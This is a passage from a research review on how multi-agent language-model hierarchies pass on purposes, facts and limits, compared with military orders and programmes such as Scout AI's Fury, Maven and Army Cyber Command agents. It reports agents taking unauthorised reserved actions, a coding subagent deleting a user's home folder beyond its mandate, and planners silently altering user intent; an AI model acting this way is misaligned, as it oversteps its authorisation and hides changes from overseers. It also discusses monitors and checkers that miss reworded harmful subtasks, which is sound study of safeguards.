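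| Version of the system | GPT-5 | Qwen3.7-Plus | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 87.9% | 81.4% | 76.4% |
| Without the check for contradictions | 73.6% | 78.6% | 73.6% |
| Told only that an error occurred | 63.6% | 58.6% | 65.0% |
| Without replanning after a failed search | 54.3% | 50.0% | 42.1% |

Replanning made the largest difference for all three models, and detailed error reports made it much more effective. The check for contradictions helped GPT-5 considerably, but it helped the other two by only about three percentage points, which could easily be chance with 140 attempts each. The missions were also small. The largest trees averaged about 30 tasks, compared with 1,364 orders for the division in the river crossing.

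Replanning can also damage the intent. When the language model was told that the two trucks would collide, it sometimes made one wait for the other. The user had asked for the trucks to move in parallel, but the control program reported no error because the new plan was safe and executable. In the river crossing, a division commander might order two battalions to attack at the same time so that the enemy cannot concentrate on either. A planner warned about congestion could send them one after the other, which would let the enemy concentrate on each in turn.

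A battalion commander who made such a change should tell the brigade commander in his backbrief. Dai and colleagues' system has no equivalent step, and it lets the language model revise the formulas as well as the tree. A safer design would have the user approve the formulas first, including one for "at the same time", and then keep the model from changing them. If no plan could satisfy all the formulas, the system would have to report failure, and the user could decide which requirement to give up.

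## Do language-model agents keep the purpose of an instruction they pass on?

In Dai and colleagues' system, a program checked the language model's plan against a set of formulas. Agents that write to one another in English have no such check, so a subagent has only the information the orchestrator includes. As an instruction is passed on, facts can change, limits can be left out, and a more familiar or easier target can replace the purpose. Researchers have measured the first two problems directly, but there is much less evidence on the third.

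### Where agents lose context

An agent's context is the text it can use while it works, such as its instructions and the results of its searches so far. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, tested a typical arrangement:

1. The orchestrator reads the user's request and divides it into subtasks.
2. It writes an instruction for each subagent.
3. Each subagent starts with a fresh context that contains its own instruction but not the user's request.
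4. The subagent searches the web and sends back only its final answer.
5. The orchestrator merges the answers.

Context is therefore lost in both directions. The subagent never sees the user's request, and the orchestrator never sees which searches failed.

Designers accept this because long contexts cost more to process and can make a model less accurate. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) goes further by instructing its orchestrator not to pass the original question to the subagent, even lightly reworded. This resembles the information hiding in Dayan and Hinton's feudal system.

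Suppose a staff officer asks an orchestrator whether the division's tanks can cross the river by dawn. The orchestrator asks a subagent, "Is the road bridge standing?", and the subagent answers yes. The subagent may have come across the bridge's 20-tonne weight limit while searching, but it had no reason to mention the limit because the question didn't mention tanks. *SearchSwarm* (2026) lists what context to provide among the judgements a delegating agent has to make, along with when to delegate and how to use the results.

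### Do the facts survive?

The earliest experiments resemble the children's game of telephone. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times. One text was a news item about a lorry driver who was fined because slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After 100 rounds through Thai, it had become a report that a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, and that there had been an explosion. Translating through French lost much less. The worst chain used four intermediate languages, and its factual accuracy fell to about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten rounds.

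These were small models from 2024 or earlier, and translation into Thai is an unusually hard test. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) used six models of the same period and kept the texts in one language for 50 steps. They measured tone, reading difficulty and length, but not meaning. Texts drifted more strongly towards a model's typical output when the model was told to continue them or take inspiration from them than when it was told to rephrase them. A battalion commander has more freedom in turning a brigade's order into his own than someone has in rephrasing a text, so an agent in his place might drift more too.

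Newer models copy much better. Zeng (2026), in *Faithful, Not Corrective*, wrote short briefs that each contained twelve facts, including names, quantities, deadlines and prohibitions. Each agent in a chain saw only the previous agent's message and had to pass on all of it. After six handovers, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had kept at least 97 percent of the facts, whatever the form of the message. Asking it to analyse the brief at each step as well made almost no difference. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small older model, kept between 61 and 82 percent. Three of the five message forms show how much the form mattered for the small model:

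| Form of the message | Facts kept after one handover | After six |
|---|---|---|
| Prose, with an instruction to keep every fact | 96% | 82% |
| A fixed form with six headings | 80% | 75% |
| A list of labelled values | 77% | 62% |

The small model lost many facts when it first put the brief into the fixed form, but few after that. Prose messages lost fewer facts at first but more later.

*Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) derives the same formula as Williamson's for a chain of agents that adds no new evidence. If the losses in Zeng's chains had been spread evenly across handovers, the larger model would have kept at least 99.5 percent at each handover and the small model between 92 and 97 percent. But most of the larger model's small loss came at the first handover.

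Zeng also replaced one name in the small model's messages after the third handover. The wrong name remained after the sixth handover in 83 to 100 percent of chains, depending on the form. The change had no detectable effect on the other eleven facts. An agent that copies accurately will therefore pass on a superior's mistakes along with his purpose.

Zeng cites a fall in accuracy from 90.7 to 22.5 percent over five stages, reported in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi, 2026). Zeng suggests that such collapses occur because each stage has to change the content rather than copy it. Commanders also change the content of an order at each level, so Zeng's 97 percent is probably too optimistic for orders.

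A larger experiment supports the same conclusion. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models real documents from 52 professions and asked for edits that could be undone, such as splitting an accounting ledger by category and then merging it again. Each edit took place in a new session. After one pair of edits, the best three models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, scored between 94 and 97 percent for similarity to the original. After ten pairs, they scored between 72 and 81 percent. Most models could edit Python code with almost no loss but did worse on most other kinds of document. The scores weight some errors more heavily than others, so they don't directly measure the share of facts that survived.

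Agents can also fail to pass on what they have worked out. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) tested six models that had to discover rules and hand them to a successor, and every model's successor lost something. A commander who realises during planning that the enemy always attacks at first light faces the same problem, because he has to put that into words before anyone else can use it.

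### Do the limits survive?

A limit forbids an action or reserves it for somebody's approval. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks for *MasDrift*, each combining work for the agents to do with actions reserved for the user's approval. In one task, the agents had to check payments to suppliers and prepare them for approval, but were not allowed to issue any until the user agreed. The agents had the tools to do both the work and the reserved actions, and nobody tried to trick them.

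Xu and colleagues gave these tasks to single agents, to networks of two to eight equal agents, and to hierarchies in which supervisors divided the work and only the agents at the bottom used the tools. The results below are averages across five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required work completed | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Two to eight equal agents | 85.7–87.0% | 0.6–0.8% |
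| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

With a third level of supervisors, the agents completed almost no more work but took many more unauthorised actions. The number of agents alone does not explain this, since eight equal agents did no worse than two. But deeper hierarchies also had more handovers and tool use, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of depth.

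Another language model read the records and judged where an agent had first weakened or omitted the limit. More than 70 percent of these losses came at the first handover, and deeper hierarchies did not lose the limit more often. This pattern differs from Williamson's model, in which every level adds to the loss, and from goal drift, in which an agent gradually departs from its goal.

Xu and colleagues argue that hierarchies break limits because supervisors restate the request before it reaches the agents with the tools. Their figures only partly support this. In three-level hierarchies of Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took unauthorised actions in 33.5 percent of tasks, but the judge found a lost or weakened limit in only 1.3 percent. The judge caught 83 percent of losses in a check against human reviewers, so it is unlikely to have missed nearly all of them here. In most of the tasks with unauthorised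 actions, the agent probably received the limit and broke it.

GPT-5.6 Sol showed the opposite pattern. Its supervisors often dropped the limit, but its workers rarely took a reserved action. When Xu and colleagues combined a Sol supervisor with workers running the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, both weaknesses came together:

| Hierarchy | Limit lost or weakened | Unauthorised action |
|---|---|---|
| Sol throughout | 46.5% | 1.0% |
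| Nano throughout | 1.7% | 9.4% |
| Sol above, Nano below | 50.9% | 24.9% |

These are averages over four kinds of hierarchy. The mixed team did worse than a team using only the weaker model, so testing each model alone would not have predicted the result. Using a strong model to direct cheaper ones costs less than using the strong model throughout, which gives companies a reason to build mixed teams.

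Xu and colleagues also describe a real case from July 2026. A user asked an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home folder. OpenAI confirmed the incident and traced it to an agent with full access to the files, which the request had not authorised.

OpenAI had warned of such behaviour two weeks earlier in the system card for GPT-5.6 Sol, a document on the model's abilities and risks. According to Xu and colleagues, OpenAI wrote that Sol could go beyond what the user intended and take destructive actions that a task did not call for. OpenAI attributed this to eagerness to finish and a tendency to treat an action as permitted unless it is clearly forbidden. Sol's restraint in the tests, where every task stated its limits, may therefore not carry over to requests that do not state them.

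### Does the purpose survive?

None of these experiments gave an agent a task with a stated purpose and measured whether that purpose reached the last agent in the chain. The closest evidence comes from Stojanovska and colleagues, whose orchestrators sometimes sent subagents to look for the wrong thing.

In one of their tests, the user asked for the release years of a list of titles without saying that they were books. One was *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, as orchestrator, told its subagent to find the release year of a song with the same title. The subagent answered 2015, which was correct for the song, but the user wanted the novel's year. As with "the guns" at Balaclava, the request had two possible meanings, and GPT-5 passed on only one of them.

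The mistake was much more common with books published after the model's training data ended. When GPT-5 had to delegate, it often added a description of what kind of work a title was. The description was correct for 93 percent of the older books that got one, but for only 6 percent of the new ones. GPT-5's accuracy on the new books fell from 91 percent when it did the search itself to 60 percent when it delegated.

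| Average of four models and four subjects | Older facts | Facts newer than the training data |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with web search | 77% | 75% |
| Orchestrator that must delegate | 77% | 66% |
| Orchestrator that may delegate | 74% | 64% |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B, all now at least a year old. Their results also differed. Qwen did better in six of eight tests when it had to delegate, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on recent economic growth figures.

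An easier target can also replace the real one further down the chain. For another 2026 novel, *The Calamity Club*, GPT-5 asked its subagent for the most notable film with that title. The subagent found evidence of the novel three times, but guessed 1913, which met the instruction's requirement for a year. The orchestrator put that year in its final answer, although it gave the user no information about the novel.

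In *Communication to Completion* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a manager agent divides software work among up to 16 workers, and each worker has an "alignment" score for how well it understands its task. This score does not show whether the manager's purpose reached the worker. It rises when the simulation judges a message to be helpful, and the simulation then multiplies the worker's progress by it, so the simulation itself makes workers with better scores finish sooner.

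Cemri and colleagues' 2025 classification of failures in multi-agent systems is the best known, but its categories are too broad to show whether agents keep the purpose of an instruction they pass on. According to Zeng, it attributes more than a third of failures to misalignment between agents, and *Herding CATs* (2026) cites a figure of 44 percent for faults in specification and design. Either category could include a lost purpose along with many other mistakes.

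### What reduces the losses?

Some simple measures help keep facts from changing. In Mohamed and colleagues' experiment, stricter instructions preserved more of the text, as did a low temperature, a setting that makes a model's choice of words less random. At the lowest temperature, accuracy on a French chain slipped in the first two rounds and then held steady. For Zeng's larger model, one sentence telling it to keep every fact worked as well as a fixed form and produced messages 26 percent shorter.

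Xu and colleagues compared two ways of protecting limits on what agents may do. In the first, a separate agent reads the user's original request and writes rules for whether the agents may use each tool now, only after approval, or never. The rules stay outside the chain of agents, and a program checks every action against them. In the second, each agent passes the rules down with the task and may tighten but not loosen them.

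| Protection | Unauthorised actions | Required actions blocked | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the original request | Fewer with every model or mix of models | At most 3.5% | Down 1.6 percentage points overall |
| Pass the rules down the chain | None | Up to 54.5% | Down by as much as 36.3 percentage points |

Passing the rules down failed because supervisors could not foresee what the workers would need, so they tightened the rules too much. Human commanders do this too, as when B Company's commander forbids his platoons to cross before daylight. *DelegateGuard* (2026) also allows permissions only to narrow, yet reports that its agents could still do useful work in three arrangements. Rules that can only narrow therefore do not always hinder agents this much, but the effect depends largely on how the system determines what each agent will need.

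Checking against the original request has a weakness too. In the main experiment, user approval was automatic whenever a rule required it, so some of the remaining violations are actions a real user might have stopped. The check also has to recognise a forbidden action, which is easy when the limit concerns a particular tool, such as the one that issues payments.

Researchers have found fewer remedies for an orchestrator that pursues the wrong target. Stojanovska and colleagues told subagents to report failed searches, but this gave only limited gains. The idea was sensible, because after a website had refused access, agents that searched for themselves still answered 73 percent of questions correctly, compared with 54 percent when the orchestrator had to delegate. But reporting failed searches does not help when a subagent was sent to look for the wrong song and finds it.

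Trying again may not help either, because a subagent can carry out a bad instruction perfectly a second time and still be wrong. *Herding CATs* found that delegation tasks failed more often than any other kind and gained the least from a second attempt. The paper suggests that the instructions were more at fault than the models' abilities.

Better messages also need a recipient that uses them. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) studied pairs of agents that each held part of the information and grouped their failures into four kinds:

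- An agent invented a value that neither had.
- Neither agent asked for what it was missing.
- An agent did not combine its partner's information with its own.
- Nobody recalculated the result before the pair stopped.

The third was the best single predictor of how much the pair lost by working together. A backbrief can expose the same failure in people.

### From office work to military orders

Xu and colleagues' tasks were all in English and took place in simulated offices, and Stojanovska and colleagues asked for facts that did not depend on one another. In the river crossing, B Company's ability to block the road depends on A Company holding the bridge, and an enemy is trying to stop both. When tasks depend on each other in this way, subagents can each do their own part correctly and still produce a plan that fails.

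The agents also worked without most of the practices that armies use to protect intent. Their superiors did not ask for a backbrief, and the subagents had no neighbouring units to rehearse with. Shattuck's company commanders had to decide what to do after their plan had failed, which is harder than passing on a list of facts. Comparing Zeng's 97 percent with Shattuck's 34 percent therefore does not show that agents keep intent better than officers do.

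The problem with unfamiliar subjects probably applies most directly to military operations. A model's training data predates almost everything that matters in an operation, including where the enemy is, which bridge is standing and what the neighbouring battalion did an hour ago. GPT-5's additions to its instructions were usually right when the books were familiar and usually wrong when they were not. An orchestrator could similarly supply a familiar but wrong purpose, as in the airport example.

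The results on limits apply better to some orders than to others. "Do not fire until I approve" is much like "do not issue the payment until I approve", and software that controls the weapon can check for approval. "Spare the village" is harder to check, because artillery fire, a roadblock or a parked tank could each violate it, and the order does not prohibit any particular tool.

Unlike the limits in Xu and colleagues' tasks, limits in an operation also change. When the bridge collapses, the brigade commander moves the southern boundary so that the battalion can secure the ford. Software that checks every movement against the original order would stop D Company at the old boundary unless the software also received the new order.

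## Which armed forces already pass orders through AI?

American forces already use AI to find possible targets and to search their own computer networks. They have also tested software that carries orders from a division headquarters to small units. In most of these systems, people still decide what each subordinate must do. The clearest public example of AI systems rewriting an order level by level comes from a commercial company.

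### Scout AI's demonstration

Scout AI is a Californian company that makes software for uncrewed military vehicles. In February 2026 it released a video in which its Fury software directed a ground vehicle and several drones to find and strike an unarmed truck. Scout AI (2026) says that it used real vehicles, with no script and no manual control. TechSpot, citing the magazine *Wired*, describes three handovers:

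| Handover | What passes down |
|---|---|
| Commander to orchestrator | The mission, in a phrase of ordinary English |
| Orchestrator to each vehicle's model | A task for that vehicle |
| Vehicle's model to the vehicle's own software | Commands for driving or flying |

The orchestrator had more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and the models on the vehicles had about 10 billion each. Scout AI describes the last handover differently, saying that the orchestrator itself writes commands in the format each vehicle's software requires.

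According to Scout AI, the commander approves the plan made by its orchestrator, Fury, before any vehicle receives a task. Fury then adjusts the plan as the situation changes and sends the vehicles "updated intent", while a person supervises. TechSpot reports that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention. Both accounts can be true, because the commander approved the plan before the strike.

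Scout AI does not explain which later changes would need a second approval. If the bridge in the river crossing collapsed, an orchestrator that moved the vehicles to the ford would serve the battalion commander's purpose but take them across his southern boundary. Scout AI says Fury enforces "operational authorities", but that would stop the vehicles at the boundary only if somebody had entered the boundary as a limit.

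Fury places a large model above smaller ones, an arrangement resembling the mixed teams in Xu and colleagues' office experiment, which broke more limits than teams made up entirely of the weaker model. That result is a reason to test Fury for the same weakness, but not enough to predict the outcome, because Fury uses different models and size is only a rough guide to ability. Scout AI's announcement describes one successful mission but does not give the number of attempts.

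### Maven and Agent Network

The U.S. military's most widely used system of this kind is probably the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and sensor data on one screen. Harper (2026) reports in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* that a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, AI models label possible targets in satellite or drone video. The user selects a target and compares the weapons available nearby by criteria such as time to strike. A person therefore decides what the order will be, using information the AI supplies.

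Agent Network is meant to add AI agents to this. The Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department, announced the project in January to develop agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the steps from finding a target to striking it. The project launched on 25 June with the American commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America.

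The Department of War's launch announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, gives Agent Network a narrower job than the January strategy does. Agents scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders within seconds. The Department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". The announcement does not describe agents passing orders down to other agents. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the Department wants units to share agents over a common network instead of each building its own.

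Leaving the choice to a commander protects his intent only if at least one option serves it. If he wants tanks across a river and the agents offer him only three ways to protect a weak bridge, he has a real choice but may never learn that the tanks could cross at a ford.

The agents themselves may also be hard to keep track of. A Defense Department security official who does not work on the project told Defense One that many offices were starting to deploy agents and that governing them all would be nearly impossible (*Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’*, 2026).

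### Army Cyber Command's agents

Army Cyber Command already lets AI agents work on the Army's part of the military computer network. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a group of about ten people, to build agents for jobs that its staff already do, such as data engineering. By August the command had 17 "mission elements" searching the network every day, according to DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*. *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that by October the task force had planned a complete network-protection team made up of agents.

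People give the agents their missions, first in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and later on the real network. Ceder, a reporter at Military Times, describes a governance board that decides which tasks an agent may do unsupervised. The command loosens an agent's limits as it improves, much as Shattuck advised commanders to give more freedom to subordinates who could use it. The command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in August that people still made every decision about risk.

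According to MeriTalk (2026), he said in October that all work had a human in the loop and that every team of agents checked in with a human team daily. He also said that an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. At that speed, an agent does about three months of a person's work between daily checks. If the daily check is the main safeguard, reviewers have a great deal to read and see an error only after the agent has acted on it.

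Eubank said that so far none of the agents had strayed, and he credited the command's tight limits. He is responsible for the programme, and neither he nor the command has explained in these accounts what would count as straying. An agent that stays within its permissions can still pursue the wrong purpose. The accounts cover a single handover, from a person to an agent, so they do not show what would happen if agents gave tasks to one another.

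### The Army's trials from division to platoon

Next Generation Command and Control covers more levels than any other American system described here. It replaces separate Army systems for artillery, supply and airspace with shared data. The U.S. Army's *Army leaders* (2026) says that every echelon can use it, from a soldier to a corps, the headquarters above a division.

The system tested by the 4th Infantry Division both carries orders and helps people decide what to order. *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control* (Heininger, 2025) describes trials in which AI models examined sensor data and nominated targets, and the commander decided whether to order a fire mission. In the division's December 2025 trial, headquarters sent fire mission orders to artillery platoons through the system, according to The Washington Times (2025), which called the result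 a qualified success.

Fire missions are relatively easy orders to send through AI. They consist mostly of a location, a time and the type and number of shells, so the firing platoon has little to interpret. An order to block a road leaves a company commander many more decisions, so success with fire missions is weak evidence that AI can handle orders of that kind.

In May 2026 the division used the system across two brigades and their support units, as the U.S. Army's *Ivy Mass exercises NGC2 at division scale* reports. In July it used the system in a large exercise against a live opposing force in the Californian desert. Major General Patrick Ellis, the division's commander, told AFCEA, an association for military communications, that about 8,900 people took part. He described the system afterwards as "functional but not optimized". The Army then declared the prototype phase over and said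 that a corps headquarters would receive the system next.

In December the Army was still working out what AI each echelon needed. Colonel Chris Anderson, who manages its data and AI projects, said computing power was almost unlimited at the strategic level but scarce "down at the foxhole". Small units may therefore have to use smaller models than their headquarters, as in Fury, where the weakest models are closest to the fighting.

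### Trials at higher headquarters

Other American trials concern planning far above the division. Thunderforge is a project of the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. In March 2025 the unit gave Scale AI a prototype contract, with Anduril and Microsoft as partners (DefenseScoop, 2025). The commands for the Pacific and Europe were to use Thunderforge to develop campaigns and divide resources across a whole theatre of war, according to Defense One (2025).

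*Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026) describes how Scale AI wants its agents to run thousands of simulations overnight to test possible courses of action. The result would be "living plans" that repair themselves as the battlefield changes. The article is Scale AI's own and partly describes software the company had not yet built.

A plan that software revises automatically would also create work for lower units. If the theatre's plan changed every night, a company might receive a new task before it had rehearsed the last one.

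U.S. Space Command has used AI to help turn its commander's guidance into an order. In November 2025 it gave that guidance and five campaign objectives to its staff directorates and component commands, the service headquarters that provide its forces. Four teams then used three AI tools to help prepare the campaign order for 2026, according to Oxford (2026), in *US Space Command APEX summit explores AI for campaign planning*. Staff collected the relevant doctrine and manuals for the tools beforehand and checked the results afterward. The doctrine gave the tools some of what a commander would normally leave unsaid. More than 70 leaders attended the four-day summit, so this order received far more attention than most do.

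### Plans, and programmes outside the United States

The Army's Project Griffin would give software more authority to act. According to MeriTalk, it would include a central component that decides how to respond to attacks on the Army's network, within limits set by a human operator. The Army planned to name two contractors on 16 October 2026. Army Cyber Command is also seeking an offensive tool that "must operate with minimal human oversight", according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks*. There is no public evidence of a working version.

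In Brazil, researchers at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica have designed a system for all three armed services. Braga, Barbieri and colleagues (2026), in *A Proposal for an Agentic AI Architecture to Support Multi-Domain Decision-Making*, would have an orchestrator divide a commander's or analyst's request among specialised agents, each with access only to the data and tools its role requires. A person would have to approve any recommendation that could affect operations or weapons. What an agent may do would depend on where it is used:

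| Use | What the agents may do | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Search and combine non-sensitive data, and write reports | Officials, who use the reports |
| Strategic | Produce analyses and scenarios | Generals and the defence ministry |
| Operational | Propose courses of action | The operational commander |
| Tactical | Give immediate alerts and suggestions | A person directly controls any effect on weapons |

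Unlike mission command, the design gives AI agents little freedom at the tactical level, where they could see live sensor data but not act on it. This prevents an agent from misusing a weapon, but people would still have to write and pass on every order at that level, so people would still make most of the handovers.

The design also includes continuous checks that agents are still working towards the authorised objective. Braga and colleagues have not built a prototype, and the South Korean system proposed by Park and colleagues is also only a design.

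Much less is public about the British programme. According to Janes, a former British Army officer said that a recent demonstration was meant to show the country's progress with drone swarms, but that most of the defence ministry's programme was classified. Such secrecy makes it impossible to rank countries by what they publish, so the amount of American material is not evidence that China, Israel or Ukraine has done less.

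### What the tests have measured

The published results of these programmes mostly concern speed and quantity. The best known comes from Thunderforge. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a Breaking Defense article, reports that planning teams using AI completed mission analysis 36 percent faster than control groups, with results at least as good. Scale AI's sponsored publication *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* has the same percentage in its title.

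The test used control groups, so this claim is better supported than most. But the summary attributes the test only to "a leading defense research organization" and does not explain how the testers judged quality. A good score could mean that the teams got the purpose right, or only that the document was complete and well written.

Faster planning can indirectly help preserve intent. In the earlier timetable, the division's headquarters used eight hours. Cutting that by 36 percent would give the levels below nearly three more hours, enough for several backbriefs and a rehearsal. But Thunderforge's figure covers only one of the seven planning steps, so the real saving would be smaller.

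The U.S. Air Force came closer to testing intent in a series of wargames in 2025. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) reports that two companies' systems produced more than 6,000 solutions to 20 problems in an hour and ranked them by the situation and the commander's intent. That is about 300 solutions per problem, so a busy commander would have to rely on the ranking. If the software ranked solutions by how well they protected the bridge when the commander wanted the tanks across, it could put the ford near the bottom of the list, and the number of solutions would not reveal the mistake.

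None of these published results compares a senior commander's purpose with what the lowest level understood or did. Armed forces may have made such a comparison and kept it secret. The Army's exercise in July 2026 was a good opportunity to make one, because a real division was operating against a live opponent with company commanders and small-unit leaders on the same network. But General Christopher LaNeve, the Army's vice chief of staff, said the Army was testing "decision speed".

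## What would a hierarchy of AI commanders need?

Each known way of losing a commander's intent suggests a safeguard for a hierarchy of AI commanders. The tests in the table used simulated office and government work, not military orders.

| Requirement | Loss it should prevent | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The original intent travels unaltered with every order derived from it. | Somebody replaces the purpose with a plausible but wrong one. | Software can detect an altered copy. Nobody has shown that agents then decide better. |
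| Each level has the purposes of the two levels above it. | A supporting unit cannot tell what its task protects. | Doctrine for people, only proposed for agents |
| Limits are separate from goals, and lower levels may tighten but never relax them. | A limit softens or drops out. | Tested, with side effects |
| Each level states its plan back, and an independent check compares it with the original. | A subordinate misreads the order or makes a plan that will not work. | Tested for limits, unreliable for purposes |
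| A level reports upward when its task no longer serves the purpose. | A unit obeys an order that has become useless. | Only proposed |
| New orders replace old ones everywhere, or the old ones expire. | Part of the force follows an outdated plan. | Tested in software, but not under jamming |
| Commanders decide in advance what a machine does after losing contact. | A machine stops or improvises at the wrong moment. | Only proposed |
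| Each level has bounded authority. | One bad decision does unlimited harm. | Proved for a single chain and tested against simulated attacks |

### Keeping the purpose in view

An orchestrator can change the purpose whenever it writes a new instruction. One protection is to attach the division commander's own words to every lower order in a form that reveals tampering. In *SentinelAgent*, Patil (2026) designs such a system for American government agencies. Each handover produces a small file with the sender, the recipient, the task, the permitted actions, an expiry time and a digital fingerprint of the previous file. A conventional program, not a language model, signs it. If anybody alters an earlier file, the fingerprints no longer match.

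B Company's system would then have both its task, to block the east road, and the general's sentence about the tanks and dawn. The extra text is easy to send, but it could make the company worse at its own job. The system might decide that the tanks matter more than the road and move the company from the roadblock to help at the bridge, which would let the enemy in from the east. The order therefore has to give the task priority for as long as the task serves the general's purpose.

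The general's order also leaves out the steps in between. "Tanks across by dawn" does not tell a vehicle on the ridge that the roadblock protects A Company. To know that, the vehicle needs the purposes of its superiors at platoon and company level, so the two-levels-up rule is still useful. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (2026) points out that older methods of coordinating software agents do not record these purposes. In one method, an agent announces a task and others bid for it, so they can settle who does what without sharing the reason.

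Human commanders stop at two levels of intent partly because they have to remember them. A machine could store all five. Better reasons to give it fewer are secrecy and the risk that a longer context makes a language model less accurate.

### Limits and authority

A goal has to change on the way down, because a company cannot do a whole battalion's work. A limit on the battalion, however, must still bind every company. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, puts this into a formula. An agent's scope *S* consists of the resources it may use (*R*), the kinds of action it may take (*A*), the classes of information it may handle (*D*), and the combinations of actions it may not perform (*X*). When an agent delegates, a program outside the language model combines the sender's scope with the scope of the recipient's role:

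`S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)`

The symbol ∩ keeps only what both sides permit, and ∪ keeps everything either side forbids. If the battalion may operate at the bridge and on the east road, and B Company's role covers the east road and the ford, B Company may operate only on the east road.

The combinations are forbidden because steps that are harmless alone can be harmful together. An agent may need to read the division's plan and to use an open radio, but if it does both, the enemy could learn the plan. Muruaga's program records what the agent has already done and blocks the second step.

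Each agent also has a budget that limits things like irreversible effects and further delegation. Muruaga proves that the resources an agent can put at risk never increase from one handover to the next, as long as each agent inherits what those above it have already used. If the enemy takes control of B Company's system, the damage stays within B Company's scope and budget.

The proof covers one chain at a time, but a battalion has four companies. Suppose the battalion may fire 100 shells and each company inherits a ceiling of 100. The companies could then fire 400 shells in total without any chain exceeding its limit. The battalion would have to divide the shells beforehand or keep a common count, which requires contact.

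Muruaga, an independent researcher, tested the program by inserting harmful commands into the agents' work, as if an attacker already controlled the model. Fixing in advance a list of the actions and resources that the task needed cut the success rate of destructive attacks from 38.6 to 4.0 percent. The checks nearly always took less than a quarter of a millisecond. But the agents' usefulness fell by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

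Limits that only tighten can eventually stop the work, as they did in some of Xu and colleagues' office tasks. Calculating each agent's limits from the original request prevented most of these stoppages. Limits such as the southern boundary also have to loosen when the situation changes, but only the level that set a limit, or a level above it, should be able to replace it.

Muruaga acknowledges that the program cannot judge whether a permitted action is the right one. For example, a battalion can stay within all its limits while holding a useless bridge.

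### Checking the plan before anyone acts

A backbrief could catch that mistake. Each system would describe its plan before acting, and a separate checker would compare that plan with the division's original order. Comparing it only with the order from the next level up would miss any error already in that order. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone calls for backbriefs as a minimum safeguard for agents that plan or schedule. They slow the agent down and lead it to refuse some legitimate requests. Even a correct backbrief doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what it described.

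Permissions are easy to compare, because one list of actions either fits inside another or does not. Patil used a program to search 2.7 million possible states of the system and found no case in which an agent passed on more authority than it had. Purposes are much harder to compare. Patil's checker searches for suspicious words, then uses a small language model to judge whether a subtask contradicts the original request. The unmodified model missed nearly every harmful subtask. After training on 190 examples, it caught most of them, but it still usually missed those that had been skilfully reworded.

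A plan can also fail to achieve the purpose without contradicting it. The plan "hold the road bridge" is consistent with the purpose "get the tanks across by dawn", even if the bridge is too weak for tanks. To find the problem, a checker needs to know how much weight the bridge can carry, as well as the plan and the purpose.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposed framework from Google DeepMind, would have agents delegate a task only if somebody can verify the result, and divide any other task until its parts can be verified. This works for "secure the ford by 0530", which a drone can confirm, but less well for "keep the enemy away from the bridge", because nobody can be sure of success until the tanks have crossed. A system that replaced the second order with three verifiable tasks could complete all three and still let the enemy reach the bridge.

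### When the order goes out of date

A system needs a test for whether its task has become pointless before it can report that it has. *Use and Disuse* (2026), which describes a memory for language-model agents, gives each purpose a reason and two exit conditions, one for success and one for when the agent can no longer pursue it. A setback meets neither condition, so the agent keeps the purpose and tries another way. For B Company, losing a vehicle is a setback, but the collapse of the bridge ends the purpose. Tolk and colleagues write that the sender must also specify how to calculate success. Two systems might use the same word for the result of a battle, even though one judges it by the forces left in an area and the other by the ratio of strength between the two sides.

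Civilian computer networks already have a model for this, called intent-based networking. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) explains that an operator declares a result, such as keeping payments available during a sale, and software translates it into technical settings and keeps checking that the result holds. The software can easily measure whether payments go through. Whether a roadblock still protects anything is harder to check, because it depends on events elsewhere.

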